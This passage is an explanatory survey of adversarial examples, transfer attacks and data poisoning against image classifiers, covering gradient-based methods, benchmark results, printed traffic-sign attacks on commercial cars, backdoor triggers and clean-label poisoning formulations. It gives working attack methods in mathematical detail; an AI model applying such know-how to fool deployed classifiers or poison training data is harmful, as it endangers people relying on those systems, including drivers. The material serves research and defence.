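# Data poisoning and transfer attacks on vision models: how far adversarial examples reach

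## What are adversarial examples and poisoned training images?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs: a person still sees a washing machine in the altered photograph, but an image classifier assigns it to an unrelated class. In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training images before the model learns from them. The trained model then makes mistakes that suit the attacker, often on images that nobody has altered.

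Both kinds of attack are older than today's neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers extended poisoning to image data in 2012, in work on handwritten digits, and adversarial examples for deep image classifiers followed in 2013.

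### How a classifier learns

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software often rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier uses this list to compute one score per class, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine this computation, number in the millions in a modern network.

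Training is the search for good weights. It starts from a set of images with correct labels and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on a given image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. For each weight, one can work out how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The list of all these rates is the gradient. The training program computes it on a small batch of images, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times:

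w ← w − η · ∇_w L(w, x, y)

Here w stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, L for the loss and η for the step size.

The same calculation also yields a gradient with respect to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 150,528 values would make the model's answer worse. Most of the attacks on images use this gradient.

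### Altering the image

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f assign a chosen wrong class l to an image x, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original.

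Small adversarial changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than much stronger random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The noise was so strong that a person could barely read the digits, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with roughly one-sixteenth the standard deviation reduced its accuracy to zero.

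Later work mostly fixes how much an image may change and looks for the most harmful change within that limit, rather than the smallest change that works. The limit is the perturbation bound ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Papers usually write it as a fraction of 255, so ε = 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the full range. The bound doesn't limit how many values may change, and normally all of them do. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x, whose correct label is y, if every pixel value in x′ is within ε of the matching value in x and the model assigns x′ to some class other than y. This is the untargeted version. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

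The bound ε is a rough stand-in for whether a changed image looks the same to a person. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε of 16/255 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Some changes that people would hardly notice, such as shifting the whole picture by one pixel, far exceed the bound.

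The simplest way to use up the allowance comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, throws away everything except whether each entry is positive or negative, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(w, x, y))

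This costs a single gradient calculation, about as much work as one training step on one image. Its weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only close to x, and the method jumps straight to the edge of the allowed region. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and computed a new gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(w, x_t, y)))

The step α is small (they used 1/255), and "clip" limits each value to within ε of the original image and to the legal range. For ε = 8/255, their rule gave ten steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that class.

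They tried both methods on Google's Inception v3 classifier, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The one-step attack halved the model's accuracy at ε = 2/255, the smallest value they tried, but did little further damage until ε reached 32/255. The iterated attack did more damage at every ε below 48/255. In both cases the attacker had the model's weights.

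Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the iterated method is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Most papers now use that name. To check whether the attack was missing much worse changes, they started it from 100,000 random points inside the allowed region for each of five test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture has good experimental support and is one reason PGD became the usual benchmark.

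### Why tiny changes add up

Changing each pixel value by 3% can change a model's output even when the model withstands much heavier noise. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose such a model labels an image "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. It has 150,528 inputs scaled between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker may change each input by ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314.

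One input can then move the score by 0.001 × 0.0314 = 0.0000314, which is nothing. But the attacker can choose the direction for each input separately. If each value goes up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, all the contributions have the same sign, and the score rises by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Reversing every direction lowers the score by the same amount. If the score was originally 2.4, a standard two-class model would give "cat" a probability of about 92%. The attack lowers the score to −2.3 and the probability to about 9%.

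If a coin toss instead decides the direction of the change to each input, the changes are as large as before, but their positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel. The sum is typically the size of one contribution times the square root of the number of contributions. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.0000314 ≈ 0.012. The aligned change moves the score nearly 400 times as far as the random one, although the two look much alike to the eye.

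In general the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The number of inputs matters because ε limits each one separately and puts no limit on the total. The example does assume that weights keep their size as images grow. With weights a hundred times smaller the same attack would move the score by only 0.047. (It also ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and can move only one way.)

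For a linear model, the one-step method finds the exact worst-case change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, and the method raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This ε, about 64/255, is large by later standards, but the digits stay readable because they are almost entirely ink and blank paper.

The linear explanation is weaker for deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build these networks largely from linear parts, because such networks are easier to train, and that they therefore stay close enough to linear for the sum above to apply. In support, they showed that the one-step attack, which the linear explanation had suggested to them, also worked on a deep network. With the same allowance, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits,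 with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict the assumption of near-linearity. Many networks divide the space of possible images into a great number of regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. They lay in different ones, and the path towards the adversarial copy crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The advantage of the iterated attack on Inception v3 is further evidence against the assumption, since on a truly linear model a second gradient would add nothing to the first. The sum therefore explains why many small changes can have a large joint effect, but it is at best a rough description of what happens inside a deep network.

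### What the attacker knows

All these attacks need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to a model rarely publish. How far an attack reaches in practice therefore depends on what the attacker knows. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide this knowledge into four items: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm (including the loss it minimises) and the trained weights. For images the features are the pixels, so the attacker usually knows them. The attacker may know each of the other three, be able to make a good guess at it, or not know it. Most research on attacks against a finished model, the "victim model", falls into three settings.

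| Setting | What the attacker has | What comes back from the victim model during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | The weights and everything else about the model | Exact gradients, without limit |
| Query attack | A way to send images to the model | Probabilities or a label for each image |
| Transfer attack | One or more other models, called surrogate models | Nothing |

White-box attacks are rarely realistic against a commercial system. Researchers run them to learn how bad the worst case is. A defence that fails against them may still give some protection against attackers who know less about the model.

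A query attack uses trial and error instead of the exact gradient. If the victim model returns probabilities, the attacker can nudge one pixel value up and then down and estimate one entry of the gradient from the change in probability. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists ZOO as one of the best-known attacks of this type. Doing this for every value of a 224 by 224 image would take about 300,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods use far fewer, and NIST reports that recent ones usually need under 1,000. Some query attacks work even when the model returns only its final label, by searching along the boundary between two classes. A service can still notice or limit hundreds of near-identical images from one account.

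In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, uses full knowledge of its weights to make an adversarial example for it, and submits that image to the victim model. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses a strict definition, in which the attacker sends the victim no queries while making the image. The attacker needs to submit the image only once, which leaves the service's operator little to notice, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) treats transfer as the realistic threat for that reason. But the attacker gets no feedback, so they cannot tell whether a change that fools the surrogate also affects the victim model's output, or in which direction to correct it. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that no transfer attack comes with a guarantee of success.

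Among the first findings about adversarial examples was that those made to fool one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Some of the images they altered to fool a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other.

The literature often calls both query attacks and transfer attacks "black-box". Demontis and colleagues use the word for an attacker who cannot query the model, while *Contract And Conquer* uses it for one who can. Some attacks combine the two, with the attacker first querying the victim model and then training the surrogate on its outputs. A success rate for a "black-box attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers tested.

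### Altering the training data

An adversarial example does not change the model, so the attacker must be able to alter each image they want the model to get wrong. A poisoning attacker changes the training set instead, and may never touch the image that the model later gets wrong. The damage from poisoning also lasts, because it is in the model's weights.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave an early demonstration of data poisoning on images in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is an older type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. They trained one on 100 handwritten digits to tell, for instance, 7s from 1s. Then they took a single image of a 7, labelled it "1", and altered it step by step so that a classifier trained with it would make as many errors as possible. In the runs they show, adding this one image raised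 the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The setting favoured the attacker because the training set was tiny and the attacker knew all of it. They called such complete knowledge generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data and work on that instead, which is similar to building an adversarial example on a surrogate model.

Poisoned training images are harder to compute than adversarial examples. An attacker making an adversarial example adjusts the image while the model's weights stay fixed. Changing a training image changes the weights that training produces, so a poisoning attacker has to predict that effect, usually for a model that hasn't been trained yet. Before training, the attacker cannot know the final weights and can know at most the data, the model's design, the training procedure and the initial weights.

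Attacks called "data poisoning" can differ greatly in their aims and requirements. The support vector machine attack was meant to cause general damage, meaning more errors on all kinds of images. The operator can usually spot this because accuracy on ordinary test images drops. A targeted poisoning attack is meant to make the finished model misread one particular unaltered photograph, the target image, and otherwise behave normally. Large networks make this feasible. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that such networks can memorise odd or poisoned samples with little loss of performance on ordinary images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Boundaries*, reserve "data poisoning" for general damage, while NIST also uses it for targeted attacks.

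An attacker who controls the labels can easily cause a targeted error by adding a few copies of the target image with the wrong label, but anyone who looks through the data can easily find those copies. A clean-label poison is a training image whose pixels the attacker has changed, but which still looks normal and has its correct label. A person who checks it sees a dog labelled "dog". This method suits an attacker who can put pictures where a data collector will find them, but who doesn't control how they are labelled.

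A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first such attack on image classifiers, BadNets of 2017, the attackers stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Unlike other poisoning, a backdoor also requires someone to place the trigger in the image when the model is used. But one backdoor works on any number of images, whereas ordinary targeted poisoning requires the attacker to choose the target image before training. Clean-label backdoors, which leave the labels unchanged, typically need more poisoned images, according to NIST. The poison budget is the number or share of training images that the attacker may change.

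The success of a poisoning attack depends just as much on how the victim trains the model. Many developers take a published model, already trained on a large collection of images, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own smaller set. Often they freeze most of the weights and adjust only the last layer. An attacker who can guess which published model they will use can download it and know most of the final model's weights before fine-tuning begins. When a model is trained from scratch, its weights start at random values, and all of them change thousands of times in response to the whole training set. The poisoned images have to keep their effect through all these changes, so a poison that succeeds in fine-tuning may well fail against a model trained from scratch.

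## How often does an image made to fool one classifier fool another?

The share of adversarial images that also fool a second classifier ranges from almost none to almost all, depending mainly on how the attacker makes them and on whether any wrong answer will do. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on a single surrogate model and tried them on a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and computes how the patches relate to each other. The plain iterated attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, and the best method succeeded 90.6% of the time. The difference reflects about ten years of work on transfer attacks.

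### The first attacks on commercial services

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples carried over between their own small networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used this effect to attack a model that the researchers could reach only over the internet. The model came from MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could send it images and get labels back, but they could not see its weights, probabilities or design.

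They trained a surrogate on the victim's answers. In one version they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained a small network on the result. Random noise images had proved useless as further training data, so they made new images from the ones they had:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇_x F_k(x))

Here k is the label that the victim gave to x, F_k is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule moves each image in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, where more labels are most useful for locating the boundary between two classes. They added the new images to the old ones, asked for the missing labels and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds brought it to 6,400 images.

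A surrogate doesn't have to be a good classifier to produce adversarial examples that transfer. The finished surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the digits that the researchers altered using this surrogate and the one-step method. The rate was 84.24% when they started the surrogate's training from 150 real MNIST images instead of their own drawings. In a parallel experiment on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%.

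These rates depend on a large perturbation bound, ε = 0.3 on the same scale, or roughly 76/255. Against a victim model that the researchers trained themselves, the rate was 22% at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5. Digits remain legible after such changes, but most photographs would look badly damaged.

A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), found that the surrogate and victim don't have to be the same kind of model. A decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the model used to create the altered digits. The researchers also used logistic regression surrogates to attack models on Amazon's and Google's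 services. With 800 queries to each victim, the attacks succeeded 96.19% of the time against Amazon's model and 88.94% against Google's.

The company names make these results sound broader than they are. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service trains a model on the user's own data, whereas Google trained its ready-made image recogniser on its own large collection. So the attackers had chosen the victim model's training data. They also needed hundreds or thousands of answers from that model, so these were not strictly transfer attacks.

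In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 photographs that five published ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They altered the photographs to fool one network, then tested them on the other four. In untargeted attacks, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images. Similarity in design made little difference. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16, an older network, fooled ResNet-50 about as often as those made on ResNet-152, a larger network in the same family as ResNet-50.

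Targeted attacks almost never transferred. The surrogate gave the chosen wrong label to every image, but the other networks gave it to between 0% and 4% of them. Larger changes to the images didn't help. Liu and colleagues then reasoned that an image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another one, and made adversarial examples on four networks together. They averaged the probabilities that the four gave to the target class y* and minimised

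−log(α₁ p₁(y* | x′) + α₂ p₂(y* | x′) + α₃ p₃(y* | x′) + α₄ p₄(y* | x′))

where the weights α add up to one and were all equal in the experiments. The fifth network, which had no part in making the images, now gave the target label to between 11% and 46% of them, depending on which network it was. With untargeted attacks on the same plan, the fifth network misread at least 94%.

They also submitted 400 altered images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew neither its training data nor its type of model, and its labels differ from those of ImageNet. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the original photograph for 76% of the targeted images made on four networks, and labels close to the target for 18%. For the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. For a photograph of a rosehip altered to be classified as "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), Clarifai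 returned the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close, and they allowed large changes to the images. The root mean square change over all pixel values was about 23 steps out of 255 for images made on one network and about 30 for the targeted images made on four networks. Most later work uses the bound ε = 16/255, which limits this figure to at most 16.

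### Why more steps can make transfer worse

The iterated attack is much better than the one-step attack at fooling the surrogate, the model it is built on, but often worse at fooling other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured this with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The one-step attack fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and three other ImageNet networks 25% to 28% of the time. The iterated attack fooled the surrogate every time, but the other three 16% to 23% of the time.

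They compare the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training set along with the general pattern. Each step of the iterated attack follows the surrogate's gradient at the current image, which soon ends up on a small local peak of the surrogate's loss that another network may not share. The one-step attack's single gradient gives a rough direction that other networks are more likely to share, but the attack doesn't exploit that direction well. The one-step attack doesn't always transfer better. When Inception v3 was the victim, the iterated attack did slightly better from two of the three surrogates.

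Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique in training. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇_x L(w, x_t, y) / ‖∇_x L(w, x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}))

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterated attack. Dividing each gradient by its norm ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, stops a few steps with very large gradients from dominating the total.

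Suppose that, after this division, the entries for one pixel value in four successive steps are in the proportions +3, −1, +2 and −1. The plain attack moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, then 2, 4 and 3, which is always positive, so the value goes up four times. Momentum keeps the value moving in the direction in which most of the gradients point, despite brief reversals.

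The momentum attack still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its success rates on the other three networks rose to between 36% and 49%. Dong and colleagues used it to win both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. To combine several surrogates in one attack, they averaged the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. This worked better than averaging the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues had done, or averaging the losses.

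### Other ways to avoid overfitting the surrogate

Most later methods keep momentum and change what goes into the gradient. One large group randomly transforms the image before computing it. The earliest of these in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM), resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size. Others shift, rescale or warp it, cut it into blocks and shuffle them, or mix in a faint copy of another photograph. Many average the gradient over N such versions at every step:

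g = (1/N) · Σ_i ∇_x L(w, T_i(x), y)

where T_1 to T_N are the random transformations. A change that depends on the exact position of each pixel stops working when the image is resized, so it contributes little to the average. The method Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS) combines random transformations with random perturbations of the image.

Other attacks replace the usual loss, which depends only on the network's final output, with one computed from its internal features, the intermediate values that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) hides random parts of the image many times and averages the resulting gradients with respect to these features. Features that matter in most of the masked copies probably belong to the object, and the attack suppresses them. A later version, the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA),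 is also meant to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those that other networks are likely to have.

There are also methods that look for flat regions of the loss, where the surrogate stays wrong even if the image changes a little more. They treat this as a contest between two changes:

maximise over x′ the smallest value of L(w, x′ + n, y) that any small n can reach

The attacker chooses the altered image x′, and n is the further small change that would most reduce the model's loss. On a narrow peak, some n reduces the loss sharply, so the attack favours plateaus, where the loss stays high for nearby images. Another network's loss is somewhat different at every point, but an image on a plateau is more likely to keep a high loss despite that difference. Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) belongs to this group. Finding the worst n exactly would be too slow, so MEF estimates it from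 a sample of nearby images.

An attacker can also modify the surrogate. Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA), for example, fine-tunes it so that its gradients more closely follow the distribution of real images in each class. Some researchers train a generator, a second network that takes a photograph and outputs the altered version directly.

### The 2026 benchmark

Until recently, most of these methods had been tested on different models and compared with different competitors. Wang and colleagues tested them all under the same conditions: 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, ε = 16/255, ten steps for untargeted attacks, and usually ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. ViT and Swin are vision transformers. The rates below are percentages for undefended models, and defences lower most of them.

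| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Plain iteration | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Internal features (BFA) | 98.4 | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
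| Modified surrogate (DRA) | 94.3 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
| Random transformations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

An attack's success rate on its surrogate barely predicts how well it transfers. Plain iteration and OPS both fool the surrogate ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time, but their success rates on ViT differ by 83 percentage points. Attacks made on a convolutional surrogate fool transformers less often than they fool other convolutional networks, and the gap is very wide for the weaker methods. Attacks in the other direction also struggle, with ten methods that used ViT as the surrogate or adapted it for the purpose fooling ResNet-50 between 25% and 77% of the time.

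Using several surrogates helps less than the early work suggests. The momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone had a 14.5% success rate on ViT, and averaging four convolutional networks raised it to 32.2%. OPS did far better than this with one surrogate. Because the four networks were all convolutional, an attack could exploit what they had in common and still fail to fool a transformer.

Targeted attacks remain much harder, even with 300 steps instead of ten. OPS, which did very well in the untargeted test, produced the chosen label for 19.7% of the images on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. An attack called Self-University succeeded on every image on ResNet-50, but on only 6.2% on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. Simple averaging over several surrogates, the method that first made targeted attacks transfer in 2016, succeeded on less than 1% of images on each of the four transformer-type victims. This test allowed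 much smaller changes to the images than Liu and colleagues had.

The best targeted results came from Learn to Transform (L2T), which chooses a new combination of image transformations at every step. It reached 80.5% on VGG-16, 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, it beat another method, Everywhere Attack, on every undefended victim, including ViT, where Everywhere Attack reached 23.0%. These figures, from Wang and colleagues, don't support their claims that Everywhere Attack is the best of its group and that methods designed for targeted attacks generally beat the others. Among the generators, M3D did better than L2T on VGG-16, at 89.2%, but reached only 32.5% on ViT.

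An attacker who uses one good public network as a surrogate can now make most undefended ImageNet classifiers misclassify a photograph. If the victim is a convolutional network, the attacker can often choose which wrong label it gives. As of 2016, such targeted attacks had hardly ever worked from a single surrogate.

### How far to trust the percentages

The benchmark counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the victim model's output differs from the correct label, even if the model also misclassified the unaltered photograph. An attack that does nothing would score about 5% against a model that misclassifies 5% of ordinary images. This matters most for low scores. Plain iteration scored only 7.5% on ViT, so ViT's error rate on the unaltered images can hardly be much higher than that. The counting rule therefore adds a few points at most to the 90.6% for OPS, but it may account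 for much of the 7.5%. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only photographs that every network had classified correctly. Targeted scores are barely affected, because a model rarely assigns an ordinary photograph to one chosen class out of a thousand by accident.

Some models are also easier to fool than others. The one-step attack in the table fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled ResNet-50, even though it used ResNet-50's gradient. A high success rate on VGG-16 is therefore weaker evidence that an attack method transfers well than the same rate on ViT.

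A more serious limit is that the surrogate and the victims in such tests have usually learned from the same ImageNet photographs, with the same 1,000 labels. A company's private model may have learned from different pictures and use different classes. The Clarifai.com experiment suggests that untargeted attacks still transfer fairly well despite this difference, and targeted ones less well. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) matched each class of the victim with related classes of the surrogate and aimed their attacks at those. Some targeted attacks did transfer this way, so shared labels are not necessary. But the attacker has to work out which classes correspond, which isn't needed in the standard benchmark.

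Claims of progress in this field also need some caution, since papers often compare new methods with weak ones. Wang and colleagues found several new methods that did worse than those already published. Variance tuning, an early refinement of momentum that corrects the gradient using the gradients of nearby images, reached 70.8% on VGG-16. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 52.9% and 64.6%. Some papers compare a method that transforms the image with gradient-refining methods alone, which makes the new method look good because image transformations tend to help more.

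*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive rule for the size of the changes to eight momentum attacks and reports consistently higher success rates. It also claims that one of the new versions, AdaNCS, transfers better than any other optimisation-based attack. That claim relies partly on an earlier paper's finding that the underlying attack, NCS, was strong. It is hard to check because the 2026 benchmark includes neither NCS nor AdaNCS, so their results can't be compared directly with those of MEF or OPS.

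Some researchers test altered images without first saving them as ordinary image files, which can inflate the rates further. Saving rounds every pixel value to a whole number and can erase part of a finely tuned change. The best methods also raise their rates by computing many gradients per step, so their lead over the momentum attack comes partly from extra computing time. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them and reporting how much computation each attack used.

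### Printed attacks on cars

To fool a car, an attacker has to print something and put it near the road rather than submit an image file. The car's camera then sees it from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Laboratory success rates have mostly not carried over to this setting. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes tests of published attacks on four commercial cars. Of 30 attack combinations, 28 failed, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

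The two combinations that worked succeeded three times out of three, so commercial systems are not immune. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported the first successful attack of this kind, using printed speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a production car on the road. The later tests cast doubt on whether an attack that works on one car will work on another.

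One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems, unlike academic test models, keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it and continue to display it for some distance. Most laboratory tests score each video frame separately, so an attack that hides a stop sign in 90% of the frames scores 90%, but a car with such a memory needs only one of the remaining frames to register the sign. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one brief mistake can be enough.

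Overfitting to the surrogate can also limit transfer. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SIB, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels until a detector reports a stop sign. In simulation, it fooled its surrogate 98.6% of the time, but its success rate was below 7% on six of seven other detectors and 20.4% on the seventh.

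Their own attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator. One loss steers the generator towards pictures that a surrogate detector identifies as a particular sign, and a second discourages features that would let people recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP". The results look like graffiti or advertising. In the same simulation, DiffSign succeeded 82.2% of the time on its surrogate and 42.0% to 100% of the time on the seven other detectors.

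The team then drove two commercial cars past printed versions, ten times per scenario, while an observer in the back seat watched the display. Between runs, the team moved each car away to clear its memory of earlier signs. The cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

That rate is far above 6.67%, but the two figures measure different things. DiffSign makes a car detect a false sign, which is the task that the memory makes easier. It also has no perturbation bound, because there is no original image to stay close to. Its pictures may also keep some of the features that detectors use to recognise real signs. When Ma and colleagues removed only the lettering from the description of a stop sign, detectors still found one in 82% of the images, while people saw one in only 19%. When they removed shape, colour and pattern as well, the detectors' rate fell to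 54%. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign picture for a real sign, and 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. The tests on commercial cars were all run on a sunny afternoon. Against a detector that the team ran itself, the stop-sign version worked 85.4% of the time in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

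## How can altered training images make a model misread an unaltered one?

An attacker can't always alter the image a model will classify. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a face recognition system at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the picture. Targeted poisoning avoids this problem because the attacker alters only training images. For example, to make a model mistake one particular fish for a dog, the attacker creates clean-label poisons from photographs of dogs.

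### A problem inside a problem

Suppose the training set has N images x_i with labels y_i, and the attacker may change P of them. Let δ_i be the change to image i, t the target image and y* the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. The attacker then has to solve this problem:

choose the changes δ to minimise L(w(δ), t, y*)

where w(δ) are the weights w that minimise (1/N) · Σ_i L(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i)

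No entry of δ_i may exceed the perturbation bound ε, and δ_i is zero for every image outside the poison budget. The first line describes the attacker's goal, a low loss on the target image with the wrong label. The second line describes ordinary training, in which the victim looks for weights that fit the training images, including the poisons. The target image doesn't appear in the second line because the victim never trains on it. Together, the two lines form a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem.

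Poisoned images affect the attacker's loss only through the model's weights, so the attacker has to know how a small change to a training image would change the outcome of training. Biggio and colleagues (2012) could calculate this for a support vector machine, whose training problem has a single best solution. A deep network's weights result from a long series of small steps, each dependent on the one before. To get the exact gradient, the attacker would have to trace the effect of every pixel through every step, of which there were about 100,000 in the *MetaPoison* experiments (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020). Numerical errors also grow along the way.

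Even a perfect calculation would apply to only one training run, because the victim chooses the starting weights and image order at random, and the attacker knows neither. Practical attacks therefore replace the two-level problem with an easier one.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues began with an easy case to poison, in which the victim fine-tunes only the last layer of a published network. The frozen layers, or feature extractor, turn each image into a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in Inception v3). The last layer is a linear classifier, which separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these features. An attacker with the same published network knows exactly which features the victim will use.

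The attacker takes an ordinary photograph b from the chosen class, the base image, and looks for the poison p that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

over all images x. Here f(x) stands for the features of x, and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries. The first term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the target image, and the second when it looks like the base image. The number β sets the balance between them. The attack alternates between two steps. It moves the image along the gradient that brings its features closer to those of the target image, then replaces the result with a weighted average of itself and the base image.

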